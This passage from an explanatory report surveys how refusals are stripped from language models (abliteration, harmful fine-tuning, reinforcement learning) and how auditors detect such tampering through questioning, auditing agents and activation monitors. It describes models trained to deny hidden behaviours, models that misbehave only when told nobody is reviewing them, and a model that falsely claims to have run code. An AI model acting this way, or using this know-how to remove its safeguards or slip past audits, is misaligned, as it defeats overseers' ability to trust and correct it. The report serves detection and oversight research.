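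Kabir and Tiganj came somewhat closer to measuring character by giving the models personality questionnaires, including one designed to detect manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits in people. Fine-tuning changed the answers most in both the Qwen and Llama families. Reinforcement learning and abliteration had milder effects, which differed between the two families. The researchers treat these results as descriptions of how the models answer set questions, and don't claim that the models have personalities.

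The comparison has weaknesses. Kabir and Tiganj ran each method once per model. Fine-tuning needed longer training to reach the same level of harmful compliance, and they acknowledge that the longer training may account for some of the damage.

The largest side effect of reinforcement learning was on how often models invented facts. Llama's rate rose from 16% to 97%. Such a rise could be a sign that refusals were removed, but a high rate means little without a reference model, because the original Qwen already invented facts in 61% of cases. The effect is also easy to remove. Fifty more training steps on 16 prompts, which rewarded Llama for admitting what it couldn't do, cut its rate to 2%, below the original's, and the model still complied with most harmful requests.

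In Halloran's six-model study, only about 100 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. Fine-tuning removed more refusals than weight editing in three of the models, and weight editing removed more in the other three. Neither method removed refusals thoroughly in every model. One reasoning model, which had refused 81.2% of harmful requests, still refused 70.6% after weight editing. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases of five kinds of model and likewise found that the number of remaining refusals varied with the model, the editing method and the effort spent. Someone may therefore have tried to remove a model's refusals even if it still refuses many requests.

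Halloran also measured how much the modified models helped with cyberattacks. The weight-edited version of every model helped more than the fine-tuned version, although in some cases the gap was under one percentage point. Weight editing therefore leaves the least damage for auditors to detect and also tends to produce the model that is more useful to criminals.

### What abliteration changes besides refusals

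Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail. The models sometimes refuse or add unwanted warnings. To stop this, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, abliterated Llama-3.3-70B. They tuned the edit on 50 court prompts that the model had refused, and its refusal rate on a separate set of court tasks fell from 6.8% to zero.

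Scores on three tests of general ability changed by less than one point, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, from 71.5 to 64.4. Refusals also became less common well outside the court's work, as the success rate of plainly harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A publicly available abliterated version of the same model reached 82.5%.

Abliteration or similar weight editing also lowered truthfulness in both of Kabir and Tiganj's models and all six of Halloran's. Counting the court's model, truthfulness fell in all nine, by 0.9 to 7.1 points. These losses are small compared with the differences between laboratories' scoring. Halloran found that the original Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers 53.8% of the time, which implies a score of about 46, whereas Kabir and Tiganj scored the same model at 55. An auditor would therefore have to run the identical test on a reference model to detect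 a loss of this size. A lower TruthfulQA score also doesn't show an intention to deceive, since a model can repeat a popular misconception without one.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared two ordinary models, Gemma and Qwen, with their abliterated versions. Each model read analysts' briefs on 60 Polish companies and bet on whether each share price would rise or fall in the coming week, making 5,400 decisions covering 18 weeks. Weekly share price movements are nearly random, so a consistent difference between two versions' bets reflects inclination more than skill.

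The researcher preregistered the prediction that abliteration would make the models more optimistic, and it did. The share of bets on a rise went up by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and by 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). A rising market can't explain the increase, because the original and abliterated versions read the same briefs and the difference persisted in weeks when the market fell. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

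Another registered prediction, that abliteration would make very low confidence rarer, failed because hardly any of the models' answers expressed very low confidence. The finding that abliterated models use fewer words of uncertainty is exploratory because the researcher finalized the word list only after the run. All the abliterated models came from one publisher, and the study covered a single task in Polish. The greater optimism might also be part of a general tendency to be positive or agreeable, and a financial task can't distinguish between the two.

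The researcher discarded the study's first run of the abliterated Gemma because its download included an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions. An auditor who compared the abliterated download with the original without checking their templates could mistake such a formatting fault for a side effect of abliteration.

### Why a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm

If a model refuses because it recognises a request as harmful, there are at least two ways to stop it from refusing. One is to stop it from recognising the harm, and another is to break the link between recognising the harm and refusing. A model changed in the second way might keep the rest of its character.

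Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal as two separate signals. They recorded activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so harmful requests it accepted were grouped with harmless ones. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

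Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations can make it refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test that the two would affect differently. In the test described in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, their summary on the forum LessWrong, they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless instruction and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

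If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, it should have pushed the model towards "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because a direction that promotes refusal words would favour "No" whatever the model's internal assessment of harm. A commenter on LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by producing typical refusal words.

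*Knowing without Acting* (2026) gives further support. Artificially strengthening the recognition of harm in ordinary Qwen2.5 and Mistral models led almost exclusively to refusals. Without the attention heads that carry the refusal signal, even a very large increase in recognition produced no refusals.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal judgement of what is harmful. This seems to conflict with the results of Kabir and Tiganj, who asked their modified models how seriously a prompt violated safety policy and how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it. These judgements collapsed in the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, while abliteration left Llama's almost intact and partly degraded Qwen's. Both findings could hold if the internal signal survives but a badly damaged model can no longer report it. Kabir and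 Tiganj's fine-tuning did enough damage for this to be possible, at least in Llama.

Kabir and Tiganj then tried to repair their models by putting the original refusal direction back into the activations. The abliterated models largely recovered, the models trained with reinforcement learning partly recovered, and the fine-tuned models hardly changed. Abliteration seems to remove something specific and leave the mechanisms around it working.

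The separation could also explain why refusals disappear in categories that nobody targeted. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between kinds of risk, but the refusal direction was much the same for all of them. Training against refusals in one category may therefore weaken a mechanism that every category uses. The researchers suggest this cause but did not test it. It fits the near-total spillover from eight prompts in Kabir and Tiganj's experiment. It fits less well with Qwen's loss of cybersecurity refusals, which barely spread to other categories.

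The separation between recognising harm and refusing is a reason to expect abliteration to cause little broad misalignment. An edit can break the link between the two without strengthening a malicious character. The chemical company's model could write false inspection records and, if the inspector asked, still say that falsifying them is wrong.

That combination would not prove tampering either. *SEAM* (2026) found the same gap generally among agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had said, when asked separately, that the right course was to stop.

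### Which routes leave the most to find

Harmful fine-tuning would be the easiest method of removing refusals for an auditor to notice, given a reference model for comparison. It reduced truthfulness in all eight models tested by Halloran and by Kabir and Tiganj, usually along with general ability. Reinforcement learning would be the second easiest to notice. It removed refusals in almost every case, but its most conspicuous side effect is easy to train away, and the others barely appeared in Qwen.

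Unlearning and abliteration leave fewer signs that refusals were removed. Unlearning hardly affected general knowledge, and its spillover ranged from slight to severe depending on the model and category. Abliteration lowered truthfulness by a few points and caused some drift in disposition. It probably leaves the fewest signs, but the ranking of the two is uncertain because Mushtaq and colleagues didn't measure truthfulness or disposition after unlearning. Helpful-only training is hard to rank because the evidence comes from one company's model and a different kind of test.

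This ranking reflects damage and lost refusals, and provides little information about malice. The studies of unlearning, reinforcement learning and abliteration didn't include the open-ended questions used to detect broad misalignment. These methods might still cause it, but the studies' results give an auditor no reason to expect it.

None of these experiments tests whether a model refuses an employer's unlawful orders. Their harmful prompts come mostly from public collections of openly dangerous or offensive requests. Kabir and Tiganj's training prompts come closest. Their categories derive from government regulations and company policies, and include deception and criminal activities. But an employer's unlawful order can look routine. For example, a model has no reason to question an order to record a valve inspection unless it knows that nobody inspected the valve.

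A fair test would need pairs of tasks that differ only in such a fact. *SEAM* pairs its harmful tasks with harmless ones in this way, and its results suggest that ordinary agents may be an unreliable baseline. When the agents answered without first reasoning in writing, they said to stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of the harmless ones. If an unmodified model would often have falsified the inspection records too, the inspector can't conclude from the records that anyone removed this model's refusals.

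## Detection by questioning the model

An inspector who suspects that a company removed its model's refusals can question the model and compare its answers with the reference model's. This requires no access to the weights, so a customer or an outside tester could do it too.

### How a behavioural test works

The inspector chooses a list of questions in advance, as OpenAI did with its 44, and asks both models each question many times. Repetition is needed because a language model's answers are partly random, so it may give a harmless answer nine times and a malicious one the tenth. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, collected 30 answers to each of eight questions, or 240 per model.

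Another language model then grades the answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common version, in which the grader gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition excludes gibberish, which might otherwise get a low alignment score.

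Harmless fine-tuning can lower a model's coherence and alignment scores. When Costa and Vicente fine-tuned a large Qwen3 model on secure code, its average coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 and its average alignment score from 93.1 to 82.1. An inspector who compared that model only with the original could mistake the effects of clumsy training for misalignment. A fairer comparison would add a copy of the reference model fine-tuned on harmless examples of the same kind, but the inspector would have to know what the company used its model for to make that copy.

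The grader may also miss subtle changes. Gemma-2-2B, a small model fine-tuned to score code as secure or insecure, could distinguish a misaligned model's answers to everyday safety questions from those of a harmlessly fine-tuned one, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model, could not. But the difference was small, and an earlier scorer of this kind had learned to recognise any fine-tuning.

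### Asking for harm or waiting for it

A direct test is to send harmful requests that the reference model refuses and count how many the suspect model fulfils. An indirect test is to ask the suspect model innocent questions and look for malicious answers, which would be a sign of broad misalignment.

The direct test measures what the inspector wants to know and needs little repetition. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. A single answer differed from the majority verdict on about 7.5% of prompts, and three answers per prompt were enough for 95% agreement.

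The indirect test provides extra evidence in a few situations. If the company has retrained its model to refuse well-known test prompts, malicious answers to other questions might still reveal that its refusals were removed. The request that matters may also look routine, like an order to record a valve inspection, so the inspector has no obviously harmful version to send. Malicious answers could also help show how somebody removed the refusals, since training on harmful answers is more likely to produce them than abliteration is.

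All of this works only if removing the refusals also caused broad misalignment, and experiments on refusal removal alone give little reason to expect that. The helpful-only GPT-4o would immediately fail a direct test but might well pass an indirect one.

Some changes show only when a user addresses the model in a particular way. Neither test will find these unless the inspector knows or guesses what that way is.

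### How many answers it takes

If a model gives a bad answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent answers is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer requires n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) answers, where p is the probability that any one answer is bad. That is 14 answers for a model that answers badly 20% of the time and 299 for one that does so 1% of the time.

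One bad answer proves little if the reference model gives them occasionally too. The inspector then has to show that the suspect model's rate is higher. Suppose the inspector accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

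Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error levels. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives a sample size of about 4,700 answers from each model.

| Aim | Rates | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one bad answer | 20% | 14 |
| See at least one bad answer | 7% | 42 |
| See at least one bad answer | 1% | 299 |
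| Tell two models apart | 80% and 19% | 7 |
| Tell two models apart | 7% and 1% | about 160 |
| Tell two models apart | 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

The rates of 80% and 19% are roughly the shares of unsafe requests that Sokhansanj's modified and unmodified models fulfilled. The formula is too rough to trust at such small numbers, but it shows that the direct test needs far fewer prompts. A few dozen harmful requests would be enough to detect a difference that large, while a small rise in malicious answers could take thousands of questions to establish.

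These calculations assume that the answers are independent. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used the same kind of calculation to plan a study and found that it would need 796 answers per condition to tell 50% from 57%, but treated this as only a rough guide because its answers came in related groups. The choice of questions matters even more for an auditor, because answers on other subjects, however many, would not reveal the few areas in which the helpful-only GPT-4o behaved badly.

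Grading errors further increase the number of answers needed. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly marks 1% of good ones as bad. True rates of 1% and 0.5% then appear as 1.89% and 1.45%, and the inspector needs about 13,000 answers from each model instead of 4,700.

Most auditors cannot draw enough answers from a model to find very rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million answers per prompt to get about 500 examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. This was feasible because it used a tiny model and cut the model's answers off at 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

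### Comparing answers to ordinary prompts

A fixed list of questions can reveal only what its designer thought to ask about. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) instead gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed. They grouped the recurring differences into hypotheses and tested these on 500 new prompts.

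One test case was a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method correctly reported that the modified model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 out of 500, but it correctly identified the modified model each time. The difference in length was much more obvious, as the modified model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496. An inspector could tell from the length that somebody had changed the model, but not that the change was harmful.

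The method failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its users were women. The model's answers to the test prompts never showed this assumption, so comparing them could not have detected it. Harmful training can also go unnoticed in a model's answers. Parekh (2026) reports in *CANARY* that harmful behaviour did not appear in generated text until more than 7.5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad.

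Asking about the right tasks can make such comparisons far more reliable. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares each suspect model with its base version on a set of tasks, looking for models trained to insert biased content when they carry out a particular task. The method worked on more than 200 models with few false positives, but it missed most of the tampered models when the set did not include the affected task. The two recurring false positives involved words that the models had picked up from ordinary fine-tuning.

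### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Several AI companies let customers upload training examples and fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The company has the training data and both the original and fine-tuned models, so it can check for tampering before the customer uses the new one. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI agent to do this (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025).

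They first made eight harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models by following published attacks, chosen because each training example looks harmless on its own and would pass a data filter. Several of the models behave harmfully only when a user addresses them in a particular way. The others include a model trained on insecure code, one whose training data was 99% ordinary, and one trained on number sequences generated by a misaligned model.

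The five benign fine-tunes used two general collections of instructions and answers (Alpaca and HelpSteer), a data set on proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code requested for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues found that this last data set did not cause broad misalignment.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the configuration, it could question both models, read training examples, get a summary of the whole data set, run Python code, or run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also rewrite the benchmark's requests to resemble the training data. It finished each audit by giving the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. For each set of tools, the researchers ran 20 audits of each of the 13 models.

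| Tools available to the agent | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model queries only | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Harm benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Queries and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Queries, training data and harm benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
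| Queries, training data and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus data summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

With model queries alone, the agent did little better than guessing. It didn't know how the attacker meant to address the model, so it asked ordinary questions and mostly got ordinary answers. When it could also read training examples, it could work out what kind of prompt the attacker had in mind and send harmful requests in that form. At the 1% limit, detection was 47.7% with the adapted benchmark, compared with 35.6% for the same tools with the standard harm benchmark. At the 5% limit, the adapted benchmark gave no advantage. The summaries helped by drawing attention to the few bad examples in the data set that was 99% ordinary. The agent had the most trouble with the number sequences, which give a reader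 almost no clues.

The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks because the five benign models received only 100 audits per configuration, so a false-positive rate of 1% allows just one wrongly flagged audit. Adding Python raised the detection rate from 4.2% to 56.2% at that limit, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at a 5% limit. A few benign audits with very high scores can move the threshold enough to produce such a jump, so the agent probably didn't become 13 times better at finding attacks. The figures at 5% are a safer guide to what each tool contributes, and they also show a large benefit from the training data.

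Repeating the audit helped too. In another version, ten agents audited each model separately and could only query it and read its training data. An eleventh agent then read their reports, investigated and gave the final score. This caught 49.4% of the harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average.

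Some of the benign models got high scores for understandable reasons. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its replies were not very helpful or coherent. Training on Alpaca can also unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The agent thought the teaching code could help an attacker obtain working exploits, and it objected to the protein data because it mistook the content for false medical information. Egler and colleagues add that a skilled enough auditor can talk even an untampered model into misbehaving, so better questioning will not necessarily reduce false positives.

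A cloud provider could use all of the tools. The inspector at the chemical company has no training data, so could use only those in the first two rows of the table. Those rows may understate the detection rate for that case, since the researchers selected attacks that are hard to detect. If the engineers simply trained the model to obey harmful requests, the standard benchmark should detect this much more often than 19.4% of the time. The study did not include abliteration, which leaves no training data to read.

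The study also does not show how much broad misalignment contributed to detection. The agent was instructed to consider lost refusals, harmful answers to harmless requests and the breadth of any misalignment, and it combined them in one score.

### Measuring how well a model plays other characters

Besides producing malicious answers, harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart and play them consistently. Costa and Vicente propose this effect and call it persona-model collapse. They had each model play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. As each character, the model rated 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5, which gave 30,000 ratings per model.

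They summarised the ratings in two numbers:

susceptibility = the standard deviation between the characters' average ratings on a question, averaged over all questions

robustness = 1 / the average standard deviation when the same character answers the same question repeatedly

For example, if a nurse gives a statement an average rating of 4 and a soldier gives it 2, the standard deviation between their averages is 1. If the averages change to 5 and 0, it rises to 2.5. Robustness falls when a character's answers to the same question vary more, so if the typical variation grows from 0.1 to 0.4, robustness drops from 10 to 2.5.

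Fine-tuning on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 70% in four large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The characters' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its ratings before the training and 73% after. Robustness fell by 75%, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of that drop reflects fine-tuning in general. The models had no detectable loss of general knowledge.

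Susceptibility is therefore the more promising signature, but it rose much less with other harmful data than with insecure code. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports raised it by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models, and several of these increases were small relative to their margins of error. Good medical advice lowered it slightly. The researchers used gentler training settings for these data sets, which may explain part of the difference.

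The questionnaire has some appeal for auditors because it contains no harmful requests, so an operator who trains a model to refuse well-known test prompts would not be preparing it for the questionnaire. But Costa and Vicente did not test models that had only their refusals removed. Susceptibility rose with misalignment in their experiments, so a model that stops refusing without becoming malicious might not show the effect.

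### Models trained not to confess

An inspector could also ask the model whether anyone has changed its behaviour. Fine-tuned models sometimes admit what their training taught them, but more training can stop them from admitting it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

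Before any training against confession, the models that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned from documents confessed on about 51%. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the more effective of two kinds of training against confession reduced these rates to about 1% and 2% respectively. A denial from the chemical company's model would therefore be very weak evidence.

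The researchers then had an AI agent investigate each model and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The agent easily found flattery, which shows in almost every answer, but it rarely found behaviour that depends on who the user is or what they ask for. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

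That tool worked mainly on models that had learned from documents. Models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit. The agent succeeded with them 22.2% of the time, averaged over all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The tools also helped less than they could have because the agent often neglected them or followed false leads they produced.

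These success rates are not comparable with the detection rates of Egler and colleagues. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the agent could not raise a false alarm about a model without one, and it had ten chances to be right. None of the 14 behaviours was a loss of refusals. If a model has lost its refusals, its answers may deny this as firmly as those of the AuditBench models, but it still has to refuse a harmful request to pass a direct test.

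In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single set of add-on weights that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. An agent using this tool succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, about the same as Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.

The add-on weights also worked on a form of refusal removal. The researchers built nine models that comply with harmful requests only when the requests are disguised. None of the add-on's training examples involved removing refusals, yet one of its top five guesses was correct in 57.8% of runs. However, the tool often attributes behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them, and Shenoy and colleagues describe its false-positive rate as high. It also requires access to the weights, and an auditor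 would need a separate version for each original model. *WaXup* (November 2026) reported better self-reports from the AuditBench versions of a smaller model after adding blends of the training models to the training set, but a higher rate of correct descriptions does not by itself mean that fewer are invented.

Another recent method watches how easily the suspect model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to show it openly. They calculate:

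recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights / behaviour score after training all of them

One test used five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five harmless counterparts. Ten ways of questioning the models failed to separate the two groups, but the training separated them. It also worked on a public model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. When 5% of the weights could change, that behaviour scored 0.64, while two behaviours the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, scored zero.

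Someone who removes a model's refusals could later teach it to refuse again. An inspector might apply the same idea to such a model by checking whether it relearns compliance faster than the reference model does. Kane and colleagues did not test this case, and they have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

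## Detection from internal activations

A model can answer all of an inspector's questions normally while processing them differently from the reference model. An inspector who has the weights can check for this by running the same prompts through both models and comparing their activations. Researchers have used this idea to build persona monitors, which look for signs that a malicious character has grown stronger, and refusal monitors, which look for damage to the mechanism behind the refusals.

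### Turning activations into readable features

At each token, the activations at one layer of a model form a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild this list by adding together a few items from a large stock of features:

activation ≈ (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + …

Each feature has a fixed direction, and only its strength changes from token to token. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, many of them come to represent recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm.

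Wang and colleagues let their autoencoder use 64 features per token. They trained it on the base version of GPT-4o, which could predict text but was not yet an assistant, because they expected the relevant representations to form at that stage. They then compared the finished GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

1. They ran their 44 test questions through both models and averaged each feature's strength over the text, leaving out the developer's standing instructions.
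2. They subtracted the original model's averages from the fine-tuned model's and ranked the features by how much they had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They tried the 40 most harmful features at 15 strengths, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and found that subtracting these reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
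4. They read the texts in which each of the ten was most active, to work out what it represents.

Steering is necessary because a feature can become more active without causing any misbehaviour. When Vetter and colleagues applied a similar procedure to four open models, most of the features with the largest changes concerned things like prompt structure. The size of a feature's increase did not predict how much misalignment it caused.

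### The toxic persona feature as a detector

OpenAI's researchers call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona", and it came tenth in their ranking. The increase in its activation separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1). For the strongest features, activations on a single question were enough to classify a model accurately, whereas counting malicious answers can take thousands of questions. Questions designed to elicit misbehaviour worked better for this than ordinary instructions.

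The perfect score applies only to the models in the study. The researchers picked the feature from a ranking based on nine of the same misaligned models, so the score doesn't show how well the feature would work on models that weren't used to select it.

The feature also responded at a lower share of bad training data than the model's answers did. In the experiment that mixed good and bad data, its activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. An operator who diluted harmful examples to keep misalignment from showing in a model's answers might therefore still cause a detectable change in its activations.

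The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tasks than in a comparison model trained not to cheat, even though the 44 questions had not revealed the cheating model's bad behaviour. The increase was smaller than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case for an auditor. They knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that elicited it and a grader that could recognise it. The two models they compared differed by one brief fine-tune, so the malicious character was probably among the most conspicuous changes. After longer or more varied training, the autoencoder might no longer fit the model's activations well. The chemical company may have spent a year fine-tuning its model on its own documents, which would make the comparison much harder.

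The researchers partly removed the need for test questions by ranking the features on samples of the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A cloud provider with the training data could rank the features this way and review the top 100, but an inspector with only the weights could not.

### Helpful features that weaken

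OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looks at the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several relate to giving advice, explaining things or answering questions. The one that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is active mainly at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, where it is stronger than any other feature. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and the answers stayed coherent.

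Many of the features that best restored good behaviour did not make the original GPT-4o very misaligned when subtracted from it. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protective, and the toxic persona and related features as active drivers of misalignment.

A weaker assistant feature is poor evidence of malice. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new character involves suppressing the default one. If so, fine-tuning a model to play a character in a children's game might weaken the feature similarly. An auditor could get better evidence by measuring both features, since a stronger toxic persona and a weaker assistant persona together would be harder to explain innocently than either change alone.

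Costa and Vicente provide further evidence for a weakened assistant. They asked three of their original models to play eight toxic characters and complete the questionnaire on moral values. None of these characters reproduced the answers of the models fine-tuned on insecure code. Costa and Vicente take this as a sign that the assistant character had collapsed rather than been replaced by a toxic one. A monitor that checks only for a particular toxic character could miss such a change.

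### Replications in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partly reproduced OpenAI's GPT-4o results in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after training both on bad medical advice. This matters to most inspectors because GPT-4o's weights are private. Arditi and Chen found features for fictional villains, sarcasm, psychological manipulation and jailbreaks that ask the assistant to be evil. Removing ten such features from a single layer cut the misalignment rate significantly, though not to zero.

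The researchers also trained a version of each model on good medical advice. In Llama, the same ten features rose in that version too, less than in the misaligned one but more than the researchers had expected. An auditor who treated any rise in a villain feature as evidence of tampering would therefore accuse companies that had trained their models on good advice.

Vetter and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject. In all four of their misaligned models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters and came from three families.

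Steering confirmed that some of these features can cause misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, made 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning had produced at most 35% in that model. But only 25 of the 126 hand-picked features caused misalignment, so a plausible label is weak evidence of what a feature does. Features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect.

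*Localize-and-Detect* looks for models trained to insert biased content. Internal signals placed every affected task among the top three suspects only when the researchers compared the suspect model with cleanly fine-tuned ones. When they compared it only with its base model, a method that uses just next-token probabilities did better than the internal signals. An inspector who doesn't know what the company trained on would struggle to reproduce the comparison with cleanly fine-tuned models.

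### Measuring several traits at once

A persona monitor doesn't need an autoencoder. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) derives a direction for each of seven traits: harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, power-seeking, acceptance of human correction, flattery and confidence. Each direction is the average difference between the original model's activations under contrasting instructions. For harmlessness, some instructions told the model to refuse dangerous requests and others told it to help with anything.

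The researchers then fine-tuned the model, saving a snapshot every ten training steps. They ran 115 neutral prompts through each snapshot and calculated:

change in trait = (average activation after − average activation before) · trait direction

The dot stands for the dot product, which measures how far the activations have moved in that direction. A statistical model, calibrated on training runs with known outcomes, converted the seven changes into a predicted rate of malicious answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

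Nghiem and colleagues tested this on 468 snapshots of four open models that they had fine-tuned on three new data sets. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous snapshots and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor based on a single "evil" direction missed 3.7% and flagged 25.5%, so measuring several traits greatly reduced false alarms. The snapshots came from only 36 training runs, and snapshots from the same run resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than 468.

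To check whether the monitor responds to harmful content or just to fine-tuning, the researchers also trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. Safe training changed the traits 72% as much as dangerous training in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The total amount of change would therefore have been misleading, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished safe from dangerous training. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous snapshots and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

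These figures depend on calibrating the monitor for the specific model and training method. A monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous snapshot of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and missed 16.4% after the researchers recalibrated it on that model. When they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, a monitor calibrated on add-ons missed about a fifth of the dangerous snapshots. The monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned before training began. This could matter if the chemical company started from a model somebody else had tampered with.

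The monitor suits a developer watching its own training runs better than an inspector who has only the finished model, though the inspector may still be able to use part of the method. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that personality directions keep much the same arrangement after harmful fine-tuning, and that directions taken from the original model can control misalignment in the altered one. An inspector could therefore extract the directions from the reference model.

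However, a direction's effect can differ from what its name suggests. Aneja and colleagues found that removing the direction they call "Evil" raised the misalignment rate above 40%, while strengthening it cut the rate to below 3%.

### Scanning for the safeguard itself

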